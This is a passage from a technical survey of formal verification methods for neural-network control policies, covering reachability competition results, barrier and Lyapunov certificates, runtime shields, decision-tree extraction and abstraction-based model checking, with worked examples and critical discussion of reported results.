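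Only 5 of the 68 entries in the full results are "unknown", which makes the tools look more dependable than they are. The benchmarks have 23 variants, so four tools could have made 92 entries. Some of the missing entries are failures. JuliaReach, for instance, could not verify the navigation policy produced by ordinary training and has no entry for it. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, also point out that participants usually know every benchmark in advance and can tune their tools accordingly. Someone who runs the same tool on a new policy usually starts from the default settings.

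The starting sets are often small as well. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's requirement only after shrinking the starting range of six variables from ±0.4 to ±0.004.

Nobody solved the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from another craft. The spacecraft's policy was trained with reinforcement learning, whereas most of the other controllers imitate conventional ones. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the nonlinear speed limit, but that can't be the whole explanation, because JuliaReach found a proof with the same limit after halving the range of starting speeds. CORA's reachable set also "explodes over time", although the simulated runs look stable.

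Of the two navigation policies, one came from ordinary reinforcement learning and the other from training that updated the weights using whole sets of inputs instead of single points. CORA verified the second policy about 180 times as fast as the first. If a policy has to pass verification, an engineer may therefore gain more from changing its training than from using a better verifier.

A different model of the same system can reverse the verification result. immrax models the network as reacting continuously, while the other tools hold each action until the next reading. The single pendulum misses its target only under immrax's model.

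Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, tests whether following a network's advice avoids collisions, a question Katz and colleagues had left open for ACAS Xu. Every second, VerticalCAS gives one of nine pieces of advice on climbing or descending, and the pilot can respond with any of several accelerations. The tools assumed a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration or, for CORA and CROWN-Reach, one who always picks the worst, so their proofs don't cover a pilot who switches between accelerations. With an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, both pilots stay clear of the other aircraft for the ten seconds checked. At 22.5 only the pilot who picks the middle acceleration does, and at 25.5 or more neither does.

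Compared with 2025, the verdicts hardly changed. JuliaReach became faster on several benchmarks, cutting the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Safety without a time limit

The competition's proofs all end at a fixed time, such as five seconds for cruise control. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, prove safety for runs of any length. They calculate the sets X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, and after each step they check whether the newest set adds anything. They have a proof as soon as

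Xₖ ⊆ X₀ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ₋₁

and none of the sets contains a bad state. Every state in the union on the right leads to a state in one of the sets X₁ to Xₖ, and all of these lie inside the union. The union is therefore an invariant. For the robot without slips, this happens at k = 2. If a set touches a bad state, the method stops with an inconclusive answer, and it may also run forever without closing.

Whether the sets close depends on the choice of shape. Bacci and colleagues use template polyhedra. The user picks a list of directions, and for each direction δ the verifier finds the largest value over the set of ⟨δ, x⟩, the sum of the state variables weighted by δ. Boxes and octagons are special cases. A box bounds each variable from above and below, and an octagon also bounds the sum and difference of each pair.

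Cruise control shows why neither boxes nor octagons are always suitable. One car follows another, and the distance between them must stay above zero. Suppose the rear car can be anywhere between 0 and 100 metres along the road and the front car is always exactly 30 metres ahead. A box stores only the ranges [0, 100] and [30, 130], so it includes states in which the cars have crashed. An octagon also stores the difference of 30 metres, which avoids this false alarm. But it still limits each car's position, and since both cars keep driving, each new set lies further along the road and is never covered by the earlier ones. Bacci and colleagues therefore chose a template that limits the distance but leaves the positions unbounded, which makes the proof possible.

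### The mixed-integer encoding

To find the limit in a direction δ, the verifier solves one optimisation problem for each action a and each polyhedron X in the current set. It maximises ⟨δ, x′⟩ subject to three conditions: x lies in X, the network chooses a when it observes x, and x′ = f(x, a) + c. Here f is the model of the environment and c is any disturbance within given bounds. The observation may also contain a bounded error. Cruise control has two actions and eight directions, so each polyhedron requires 16 such problems.

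Since the same x appears in the condition on the network and in the dynamics, the connection between state and action survives within each step. For the robot on [1.5, 2.5], the largest position after "forward" is 3, because the network chooses forward only up to x = 2. Applying forward to the whole interval gave 3.5. (The encoding allows both actions in a tie, so the set becomes [1, 3] instead of [1, 3), and it is still an invariant.)

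The problem is a mixed-integer linear program, in which all conditions are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. These variables represent the ReLU units. For a unit with weighted sum v and output r, the conditions are

0 ≤ r − v ≤ M · s and 0 ≤ r ≤ M · (1 − s), with s equal to 0 or 1.

If s = 0, then r = v and the unit is active. If s = 1, then r = 0 and v can't be positive, so the unit is inactive. The constant M must be at least as large as any value the unit can take.

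Nonlinear dynamics need another approximation. The verifier divides the relevant variables into a grid of small boxes and calculates a range of possible results for each box. For example, if an angle lies between 0.1 and 0.2 radians, its sine lies between 0.099 and 0.199. Additional integer variables then select the box that applies. This works only if the template bounds every variable that appears in a nonlinear equation.

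### A ball, two cars and a pole

Bacci and colleagues tested policies with two hidden layers of 64 units each, or 32 in the task where the policy hits a ball to keep it bouncing. In cart-pole, the policy moves a cart to keep the pole on top within 12 degrees of upright. They allowed 300 seconds per policy on a four-core computer. The averages cover only the successful proofs.

| Task | Template | Proved safe | Average k | Average time |
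|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | box | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Ball | octagon | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

Boxes and octagons never succeeded on cruise control or cart-pole. A simpler method also failed on every policy. It calculated from the network alone the ranges of observations that could lead to each action, then used them as conditions in the dynamics.

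For cruise control with exact sensors, the sets closed after an average of 467 steps, or about 47 seconds of driving, and the proof then holds for all later time. With a small sensor error, only 5 of the 22 policies were proved safe. The method can't show that a policy is unsafe, so this result doesn't establish Bacci and colleagues' claim that few agents "retained safety". The other 17 may be unsafe, or their sets may have been too loose or too slow to close.

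The printed settings for cruise control can't all be right. The rear car can start as little as 30 metres behind the front one, driving 8 metres per second faster, and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. It would close 32 metres before matching the front car's speed, so no policy could avoid a crash from there. Yet 20 policies passed verification. One of the numbers is probably a misprint, so it is unclear exactly which starting states the proofs cover.

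The cart-pole proofs seem to have a different kind of gap. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this ReLU encoding requires bounded values. In cruise control, the network's only inputs are the distance and the rear car's speed, and the template bounds both. In cart-pole, the inputs also include the cart's position and speed, which the template leaves unbounded, so no constant M is large enough for every state. As described, the proofs therefore cover only positions and speeds at which no unit exceeds M.

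### What the method needs

Reachability analysis requires equations for the environment, and a proof applies only to the behaviour those equations describe. In Bacci and colleagues' cruise control model, the front car always drives at 28 metres per second, so the proof holds for unlimited time but doesn't cover braking. The ARCH benchmark includes braking, but the proof covers only five seconds. An engineer can allow for some uncertainty by adding a bounded disturbance, but this makes the reachable sets larger and produces more false alarms.

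The systems are also small. Bacci and colleagues' tasks have two to six state variables, and the ARCH benchmarks have at most 12. The ARCH networks have no more than a thousand units and five hidden layers, which makes them far smaller than the largest networks handled by tools that verify single decisions. CROWN-Reach's developers expect its bounds to scale to very large networks, but the current benchmarks don't test this.

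Gross and Spieker point out that their method, unlike that of Bacci and colleagues, doesn't have to encode the network in a mixed-integer program. The contrast is fair, but Gross and Spieker's method needs a finite set of states, while Bacci and colleagues work directly with real-valued positions and speeds. Gross and Spieker also list the 2021 paper by Bacci and colleagues among works on stochastic policies, although its policies always choose the action with the highest score.

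Verification often gives no answer on the harder tasks. Bacci and colleagues obtained 32 proofs in 56 attempts across the cruise control and cart-pole experiments. When there is no proof, the engineer can allow more time, split the starting set or design a better template, but cannot tell from the result which of these would help, or whether the policy is unsafe.

Stochastic policies cause the same difficulty here as for a solver, because the sets must include the result of every possible action, however unlikely. Bacci and Parker later used template polyhedra to bound the probability of failure instead, in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

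## Proving a simpler controller or a certificate instead

Reachability tools often fail because the network's outputs are hard to bound tightly, and each overestimate makes the next reachable set larger. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by proving a short program safe, without analysing the network's weights. The program takes over whenever the network is about to leave the region the proof covers. Researchers call this kind of safeguard a shield. Other researchers replace the network with a decision tree, or train a second network whose output helps prove that the first one is safe.

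### Fitting a program to the network

The engineer starts with a sketch, which is a program with blanks in place of some numbers. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, with angle η and angular velocity ω, Zhu and colleagues use the sketch

action = θ₁η + θ₂ω.

A search algorithm then chooses values for θ₁ and θ₂. It starts with both at zero and shifts them slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction. It simulates the pendulum with each version and moves towards the better one. A version scores well if its actions are close to the network's in the states it visits, and it loses many points for entering an unsafe state. The search produced −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes harder the further the pendulum leans and the faster it falls.

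Such a simple formula can be enough because the program only has to keep the pendulum safe, not match the network's performance. The network is still useful as a guide. When Zhu and colleagues limited the force on the pendulum, they couldn't train a working linear program directly despite much tuning, but imitating a trained network quickly produced one.

### Three conditions for a barrier

The next step is to prove the fitted program safe by finding an invariant. Zhu and colleagues look for one of the form E(s) ≤ 0, where E is a polynomial in the state variables, normally of degree four or less. It has to satisfy three conditions:

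- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′.

Every run starts with E at or below zero, and E never rises, so no run reaches an unsafe state. A function that satisfies these conditions is a barrier certificate. The argument is k-induction with k = 1, except that an algorithm finds the invariant.

The third condition is stricter than necessary, since E only has to stay at or below zero once it is there. But the stricter version makes the problem convex, meaning that the average of any two solutions is also a solution, and fast solvers exist for such problems.

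However, some safe programs have no certificate of this kind. Without slips, the robot near the drop never leaves [0, 3), and E(x) = x − 3 is negative exactly on that part of the track. But a step forward from 1.5 to 2.5 raises E, which breaks the third condition. No other polynomial works either. For every x from 1 up to 2, the robot moves from x to x + 1 and back, so E would need the same value at both positions. Only a constant polynomial has this property, and a constant can't separate safe states from unsafe ones.

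### Adding a branch for each counterexample

If the solver finds no invariant, it can't produce a failing run, and the program may still be safe. Zhu and colleagues therefore use an initial state that no invariant covers yet as the counterexample. Their algorithm picks such a state and tries to fit and verify a program for the initial states around it, halving this neighbourhood until a proof succeeds. It then looks for another uncovered initial state and repeats. Each success adds a branch to the program, of the form "if the state lies in this invariant, use this formula".

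This is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which alternates between proposing a candidate and using its failures to find a better one. Counterexample-guided abstraction, despite its similar name, refines a model of the system instead of a program.

In one example, an oscillator starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. The invariant for the first formula, 0.39x − 1.41y, did not include the initial state (2.249, 2). The algorithm added a second formula, 0.88x − 2.34y, whose invariant covered the remaining initial states. The combined program is safe because each formula keeps the system inside that formula's invariant. The algorithm is not guaranteed to finish, because the neighbourhoods can keep shrinking, but it finished on all 15 benchmarks.

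### Overriding the network

The proof so far covers only the program. Zhu and colleagues therefore run the program alongside the network, with a shield that chooses between their actions. At each step, the shield uses the model of the environment to predict the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state lies in the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it uses the program's action, which keeps the system inside the invariant. By induction, the system stays safe whatever the network does.

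Suppose the robot's wheels never slip, and its shield uses the invariant [0, 3) and the original policy as the program. After retraining, the network chooses forward at 2.5. This would take the robot to 3.5, outside the invariant, so the shield uses the program's action, back, and the robot moves to 1.5.

The shield is more restrictive here than necessary. From 3.5 the robot could still go back, and [0, 4) is also an invariant. A shield based on this larger set would let the robot move to 3.5. A shield based on an invariant that is too small keeps the system safe but overrides harmless actions.

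Zhu and colleagues tested each of their 15 systems in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps. The table shows six of them.

| System | State variables | Hidden units | Failures without shield | Branches | Time to build shield | Overrides | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre cooling | 3 | 440 | 0 | 1 | 168 s | 0 | 4.7% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 440 | 60 | 3 | 1,107 s | 65 | 9.7% |
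| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 47 | 4 | 998 s | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 500 | 61 | 1 | 185 s | 236 | 4.7% |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1,200 | 40 | 1 | 1,217 s | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 440 | 371 | 1 | 618 s | 93,703 | 21.3% |

The shields prevented every failure. Overrides were rare, and even the oscillator's 93,703 were under 2 per cent of its five million decisions. In seven of the 15 systems, the network never failed and the shield never overrode it. These results come from simulation, so they can't show whether the models match real systems.

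The platoon had many more overrides than failures because the network often repeated its unsafe choice right after a correction. For the oscillator, about a quarter of the overrides were unnecessary.

The method handled 18 state variables, more than any system in the ARCH competition. It also adapts well when the environment changes. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in cart-pole by 15 centimetres, a network trained on the old pole failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. Building a new shield took 239 seconds, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds.

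### Replacing the network with a decision tree

An engineer can also use the network to train a simpler policy and then discard the network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, an algorithm that turns a network into a decision tree. The tree is a series of tests, each on a single state variable, that leads to an action. The robot's policy is a tree with one test, whether x is at least 2.

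VIPER first collects examples of the network's decisions and fits a tree to them. It then runs the tree, records what the network would have done in each state the tree visits, and fits a new tree to all the examples so far. Running the tree matters because its mistakes can lead to states the network never visits. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. For the robot, position 3 would count for more than position 0, because a wrong action at 3 is fatal. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and were about a tenth the size of those from an earlier method without this weighting.

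A decision tree divides the state space into boxes with one action each. If the environment is piecewise linear, the whole system is too, and an ordinary SMT solver can handle it. Bastani and colleagues used this on a simplified version of Pong, in which the player must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The solver first found a counterexample, which they fixed by making the paddle slightly longer, changing the game rather than the policy. They then proved that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps, so the player never loses.

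The cart-pole proof is weaker because it covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion. For the original Atari version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no model of the game, so they checked only whether small changes to the input could alter the tree's decision.

The trees matched the networks' rewards in all these tasks. However, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER handles only discrete actions and that people can't follow the decisions of its deep trees by hand. Zhu and colleagues' programs output continuous actions, such as the force on a pendulum.

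### Training a certificate along with the policy

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, keep a network in control and train a second network, V, as its certificate. V assigns a number to each state. For some constants α > β and ε > 0, it must satisfy three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ β for every initial state x.
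- V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, where x′ is the state that follows x under the policy.
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x.

V starts at or below β and keeps falling until the run reaches the goal, so the run can't enter an unsafe state before then. This is the barrier part of the certificate. V also has a lower bound, so it can't keep falling by ε forever, and the run must eventually reach the goal. Functions used to prove that a run reaches the goal in this way are called Lyapunov functions, and they behave like the energy of a system that gradually comes to rest.

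For example, suppose the robot never slips, starts in [0, 2) and must reach [2, 4) without falling. Let V(x) = 2 − x on the track and V(x) = 10 beyond the edge. With β = 2, α = 3 and ε = 1, all three conditions hold, because each step forward from [0, 2) lowers V by 1.

The proof that a run reaches the goal doesn't give a useful limit on how many steps it takes. Mandal and colleagues set β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷. If the lowest value of V were −10, a run could take 110 million steps and still satisfy the conditions. In simulations they ran before training any certificates, most of their networks reached the goal in 50 to 60 steps.

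The conditions involve only one step, so the query contains one copy of the policy and two of the certificate, however long the runs are. Copying the policy for every step, as whiRL does, would take about 50 copies. Mandal and colleagues train the policy and certificate together, then use Marabou to look for states that violate the conditions. If it finds one, they add nearby states to the training data and retrain both networks. This is another CEGIS loop, but here the counterexamples also change the policy.

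### The docking spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues tested the method on a spacecraft docking task like the one nobody solved in the ARCH competition, with the same kind of speed limit. The policy had 40 hidden units and the certificate had 60. A standard certificate succeeded in only one trial, for the smallest starting region. Fixing the certificate's values in the goal and the unsafe region in advance made training easier, and this version worked for starting regions extending up to 3 metres from the target in each direction. For larger regions, every trial reached the 12-hour limit.

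To cover larger regions, they trained a chain of policies, each with its own certificate. A policy for distant starting points only has to bring the system into the region that the next certificate covers, where the next policy takes over.

| Starting region | Policies in chain | Shortest total time | Average total time | Successful trials, last policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 m | 1 | 1.2 hours | 1.9 hours | 5 of 5 |
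| up to 3 m | 1 | 1.0 hours | 1.8 hours | 2 of 5 |
| up to 3 m | 2 | 2.4 hours | 2.6 hours | 5 of 5 |
| up to 5 m | 2 | 1.8 hours | 3.0 hours | 5 of 5 |
| up to 11 m | 5 | 5.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 5 of 5 |

The times for longer chains are misleadingly short because they include only the fastest trial for each earlier policy. The chain that reaches 11 metres starts with the 3-metre policy, for which three of the five trials failed.

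Entrants in the ARCH competition had to verify the docking policy as given, while Mandal and colleagues could retrain theirs until the proof succeeded. Their result shows that a small network can be provably safe at this task, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to verify an existing policy without changing it.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that such methods become harder to scale as the policy, the certificate or the number of state variables grows. Recent work tries to make the checking more efficient. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a certificate to be valid, so its algorithm can also show that a certificate is wrong. A wrong certificate doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe, since another certificate might work.

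The method for proposing certificates doesn't have to be reliable, as long as the checker is sound. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to propose certificates and an SMT solver or the proof assistant Lean to check them.

### Is the network safe, or only the shielded system?

Zhu and colleagues present their work as a way to verify neural network policies, but acknowledge that the proof about the program "does not automatically lift" to the network. Without the shield, the pendulum's network would fail as often as before.

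But nobody has to deploy the network alone. If a car always drives with its shield on, its passengers need only the combined system to be safe. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to performance and measures the reward of the shielded system, since the shielded actions are the ones the system takes.

This reply is convincing for safety, but it means a shield provides almost no information about the network's quality. Suppose the robot's network always chose forward. With the shield for [0, 3), the robot would still go back from every position at or beyond 2, as it did under the original policy. The network would be useless, yet the same proof would hold for the combined system. An engineer who wants to know whether training worked has to count the overrides or check the network separately.

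VIPER and the method of Mandal and colleagues avoid this problem because the controller they verify is the one that runs. In both cases, though, that controller differs from the network the engineer started with.

### What the guarantee costs

All these proofs need an accurate model of the environment, and a shield also relies on that model whenever it predicts the next state. Zhu and colleagues approximate continuous motion in steps of 0.01 seconds and warn that this can be inaccurate for strongly nonlinear systems. They also allow for disturbances within fixed bounds, which they propose to estimate by fitting a normal distribution to measurements. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so a disturbance could still exceed the bounds.

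The engineer also has to choose a suitable degree for the invariant. For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues found no invariant of degree two within two hours, but found one of degree four in 23 seconds. For the eight-car platoon, they found invariants of degrees two and four, but the search at degree eight timed out. Higher degrees usually allow larger invariants, and so fewer overrides, but take longer to evaluate. For the self-driving car, going from degree four to eight raised the extra running time from 7 to 27 per cent.

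Shields can also reduce performance. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) measured how many steps a system takes to settle into a steady state. The networks alone took 13.3 steps on average, the networks with shields 23.6, and the shields' linear controllers alone 25.1, so shielding removed most of the networks' speed advantage. Zhu and colleagues found a larger benefit from keeping the network, with shielded networks settling faster than the programs alone on every benchmark and 3.5 times as fast for the self-driving car.

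Shi and colleagues tested shields from their own tool, Aegis, which replaces the polynomial invariant with a simpler check. If the network's action differs from that of a verified linear controller by more than a threshold, the shield uses the controller's action. On eight systems, Aegis's shields added less than half as much running time as Zhu and colleagues' shields and overrode the network about a third fewer times. Neither kind of shield allowed a failure in 1,000 runs per system.

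However, Aegis gives a weaker guarantee. Shi and colleagues prove that the linear controller is safe, but they choose the threshold by counting failures in simulated runs. The proof doesn't extend to the combined system, because an action close to a safe one can still be unsafe. With random thresholds, the system failed more often than it did with no shield, in an average of 117 of 1,000 runs compared with 79.

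### Shields for systems that can always fail

If the robot's wheels can slip, either action can take it from 2 to 3 and from 3 over the edge, so a shield can only limit the risk.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that does this using a probabilistic model. Before the policy runs, an algorithm calculates how likely each action in each state is to eventually lead to an unsafe state. The shield then allows only actions whose risk is below a chosen limit, or the least risky ones if none qualify. The robot would need a version that calculates risk over a limited number of steps, because over an unlimited run it is certain to fall. With a risk limit of 0.05, neither action would qualify at position 3, where even going back has a 0.1 probability of an immediate fall. The shield would then allow only going back, the less risky action.

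The calculated risks are only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by letting an adversary choose the transition probabilities from a permitted set. Its shields must leave the policy at least one allowed action, whatever the adversary chooses.

A small risk per step can add up over a long run. The shields in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* keep the system inside a safe set with probability at least 1 − ε at each step, so the guaranteed probability of staying inside for T steps is only (1 − ε)ᵀ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that is about 37 per cent.

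## Merging states so that a model checker can finish

Barrier certificates and shields rely on a proof about a single step. A model checker instead explores every state a system can reach, which lets it check liveness and the order of events as well as safety. It can finish only if the number of states is finite and not too large. The robot near the drop has infinitely many positions between 0 and 4, so an engineer must first merge them into a small number of cells.

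### Cells and the moves between them

An abstraction divides the states into cells and treats each cell as a single state. It has a transition from cell A to cell B if any state in A can move to a state in B. A cell is bad if it contains a bad state.

Replacing every state in a real run with its cell gives a run of the abstraction. So if no run of the abstraction reaches a bad cell, no real run reaches a bad state. The abstraction can reach a bad cell even when no real run reaches a bad state, because a run of the abstraction can enter a cell at one state and leave it from another.

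Without slips, the cells [0, 2) and [2, 4) are enough to prove that the robot never falls. The robot goes forward from every position in [0, 2) and back from every position in [2, 4). Both moves end in [1, 3), so neither cell has a transition to positions at or beyond 4.

With slips, going back from [2, 4) can also lead to [3, 5), so this cell now has a transition over the edge. The robot starts at position 2, which lies in the same cell, so the abstraction contains a one-step fall. This fall is spurious, because a slip from 2 leads only to 3. Splitting the cell at 3 removes it. The remaining fall is real and takes two steps, a slip from [2, 3) to [3, 4) and a second slip over the edge.

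Merging can also create false loops. Suppose the robot never slips, starts in [0, 2) and must eventually reach position 2 or beyond. It can move from 0.5 to 1.5, so the cell [0, 2) has a transition to itself, and the abstraction contains a run that stays there forever. Splitting the cell at 1 removes the loop, because the robot must go from [0, 1) to [1, 2) and then to [2, 3).

### The refinement loop

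Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automates this splitting. Edmund Clarke and others introduced it in 2000 for conventional systems. It starts with a coarse abstraction and repeats three steps:

1. The model checker tests the property on the abstraction. If it holds, the real system has the property too.
2. If it fails, the tool checks whether the real system can follow the counterexample. If so, the property is false.
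3. If not, the tool splits cells to remove the spurious counterexample and starts again.

For the robot with slips, the loop ends in the second round, when it finds the real two-step fall. With real-valued states, the loop may never end, because each split can leave another spurious run.

For a trained policy, the difficult part is finding the transitions, since they depend on which actions the network chooses within each cell. One solution is to train the network to choose a single action per cell. Another is to use an SMT solver to check each possible transition.

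### Training the network on cells

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) takes the first approach. During training, the tool looks up the cell that contains the current state and gives the network the cell's lower and upper limits for each variable instead of the state, so a system with n variables needs a network with 2n inputs. As in BBReach, the network then chooses the same action throughout a cell.

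After each round of training, Trainify runs the network once for every cell it reaches. It then calculates a box that encloses all the states the chosen action can lead to, and adds a transition to every cell the box overlaps.

For example, the mountain car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Take the cell with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, and suppose the network chooses a force of 0.001. The next position is the old position plus the velocity, so it lies between 0 and 0.22. The next velocity is

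v + 0.001 − 0.0025 · cos(3p),

where p is the position and v the velocity, so it lies between −0.0015 and 0.0189. If all cells have the same size, this box overlaps four of them.

The calculation never uses the network's weights, so the network can have any size and any activation function. But the proof is sound only if the boxes are large enough, because a box that is too small can omit a transition that leads to a failure. Trainify finds the boxes' limits with SciPy, a library for numerical computing, and numerical optimisers generally don't prove that they have found the true maximum. In their own version of this example, Jin and colleagues give 0.0165 as the highest velocity, but their equation gives a higher value.

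### Splitting cells and training again

If a property fails, Trainify splits the cells where it fails and resumes training, without checking whether the counterexample is real. Skipping this check adds extra rounds, though the policy may change in the next round anyway. It also means Trainify can never conclude that a task is impossible. If the robot's wheels can slip, no policy can rule out a fall, and the loop would keep splitting cells forever.

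Halving a cell in all n variables would produce 2ⁿ new cells, so Trainify splits it only in the variables that appear in the property. This rule can leave false alarms. In the mountain car example, the goal concerns only the position, so Trainify splits only the position. The cell above includes a velocity of 0, so the abstraction allows the car to stay in it forever, however finely the position is divided. The real car can't stay, because it loses at least 0.001 of velocity at every step there. Only narrower velocity ranges would remove the loop. Trainify's success on this task presumably depended on starting with narrow ones, but Jin and colleagues don't report their cell counts.

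For systems with many variables, the tool can also merge cells that differ only in variables the property doesn't mention. Proofs remain valid, but this merging too can add false loops. For example, the mountain car passes through the same positions moving left and then moving right, so a model that keeps only the position allows it to rock back and forth forever.

### What Trainify proved

Jin and colleagues wrote their properties in ACTL, a logic for statements about all runs. Proofs of such statements carry over from cells to the real system, whereas a proof that some run exists might not, because that run could exist only in the cell model. They compared each policy with one trained in the ordinary way and checked with the reachability tool Verisig 2.0. The table gives the results for the larger network in each task. B1 and B2 are standard nonlinear control problems, and in Tora an arm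 inside a cart has to steady the cart, which is attached to a spring. Trainify's times are averages per round.

| Task | Property | Hidden units | Trainify | Ordinary training, Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | eventually reaches the hilltop | 400 | proved, 29 s | proved, 3,709 s |
| Mountain car | fast enough near position 0.2 | 400 | proved, 7 s | not supported |
| Pendulum | stays within 90 degrees | 384 | proved, 1 s | not supported |
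| Cart-pole | stays within limits for n steps | 192 | proved, 3,266 s | not supported |
| B1 | eventually reaches the target | 200 | proved, 66 s | proved, 28 s |
| B1 | stays in the safe region | 200 | proved, 4 s | proved, 28 s |
| B2 | eventually reaches the target | 200 | proved, 1 s | unknown, 55 s |
| B2 | stays safe until it reaches the target | 200 | proved, 2 s | not supported |
| Tora | stays within limits for n steps | 600 | proved, 1,242 s | proved, 6,829 s |

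Including the smaller networks, Trainify proved all 16 combinations of network and property, and Verisig proved 8. The comparison favours Trainify, because it retrains the policy until the proof succeeds, while Verisig checks a fixed policy. In addition, six of Verisig's eight failures were cases it doesn't support. The times do confirm that network size hardly affects how long Trainify takes. Going from 32 to 400 hidden units on the mountain car raised its time from 27 to 29 seconds, and Verisig's from 46 to 3,709.

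Trainify's policies earned almost the same average rewards as ordinarily trained ones. Their rewards were higher in four of the ten pairs, equal in four and lower in two. Both lower rewards were on B2, where the ordinary policies scored −26 and −24 and Trainify's scored −29 and −27. But in simulation the higher-scoring ordinary policies violated the requirement to reach the target 27 and 23 times, while Trainify's never did.

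Jin and colleagues describe the extra training time as slight, which is true for the mountain car but not for Tora, where each round took about twice as long as ordinary training. They don't report the number of rounds, so the total training time is unclear.

They also added noise to the states that the networks received. Under moderate noise, the rewards of Trainify's policies fell more slowly, because a small error usually leaves the state in the same cell. Near the edge of a cell, though, even a tiny error can change the action.

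### How the number of cells grows

A grid that divides each of n variables into m ranges has mⁿ cells. With 100 ranges per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and seven give 10¹⁴. The model checker only has to check the cells that the policy can reach, which may be far fewer.

Trainify's predecessor, *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), used a fixed grid without refinement and did report cell counts. It stopped after ten million cells. These are the results without disturbances:

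| Task | Variables | Property | Cells visited | Time | Search complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | stays within 90 degrees | 1,100 | 2 s | yes |
| Mountain car | 2 | eventually reaches the goal | 1.3 million | 19 minutes | yes |
| Cart-pole | 4 | stays within limits | 10 million | 4.1 hours | no |
| Four-car platoon | 7 | no collision | 10 million | 6.0 hours | no |

The pendulum and mountain car have the same number of variables, but the mountain car visited over a thousand times as many cells. Its cells were only 0.00001 wide in position, and the car travels through much more of the state space. The complete proofs cover only very small starting regions. The mountain car starts at rest within an interval 0.0001 wide. When Jin and colleagues allowed a disturbance of the same size at each step, the number of cells tripled to 3.9 million.

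They describe the two incomplete results as partially verified. The search visits cells in order of their distance from the start, so a search that stops early can at best rule out a failure during the first few steps. The platoon search may not rule out even that, because its starting region spans ten ranges in each of the seven variables, or ten million cells. A search that began with all of them would have reached the limit before the first step.

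Smaller cells can sometimes reduce the work of verification, because they reduce the error in each transition. In another experiment with cart-pole, Jin and colleagues trained policies on four different grids and allowed the pole to lean by up to 0.22 radians. The coarsest grid produced a violation, which may have been spurious. The next two gave proofs, with 510,000 cells for the coarser and 350,000 for the finer. The finest grid reached the limit of one million cells without an answer. When the pole was allowed to lean by only 0.209 radians, none of the four grids gave a proof. An engineer therefore has to find a suitable cell size by trial and error, and every trial produces a different policy.

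BBReach, from the same research group, cuts its reachable sets along the edges of the cells and merges neighbouring results instead of building a complete model of the cells. In an example by Tian and colleagues, two boxes become one, and about a fifth of the new box lies outside both. Merging therefore reduces the number of boxes but loses precision. Tian and colleagues used seven tasks with two to six variables, and training on cells took at most eight seconds longer than ordinary training. Min Zhang, who worked on all three projects, lists systems with many variables as an open problem in *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022).

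### Asking a solver about each transition

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) builds the abstraction after training and leaves the policy unchanged. States that satisfy the same predicates, which are conditions such as x ≥ 2 or x ≤ y, belong to the same cell. The state variables must be whole numbers within fixed ranges, so the method suits planning problems better than physical motion.

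For each possible transition, an SMT solver looks for a state in the first cell where the network chooses the required action and that action leads to the second cell. Take the robot on whole-number positions without slips. To find out whether it can go over the edge from the cell with positions 2 and 3, the solver needs an x with

2 ≤ x ≤ 3, x + 1 ≥ 4 and z(x) < 0.

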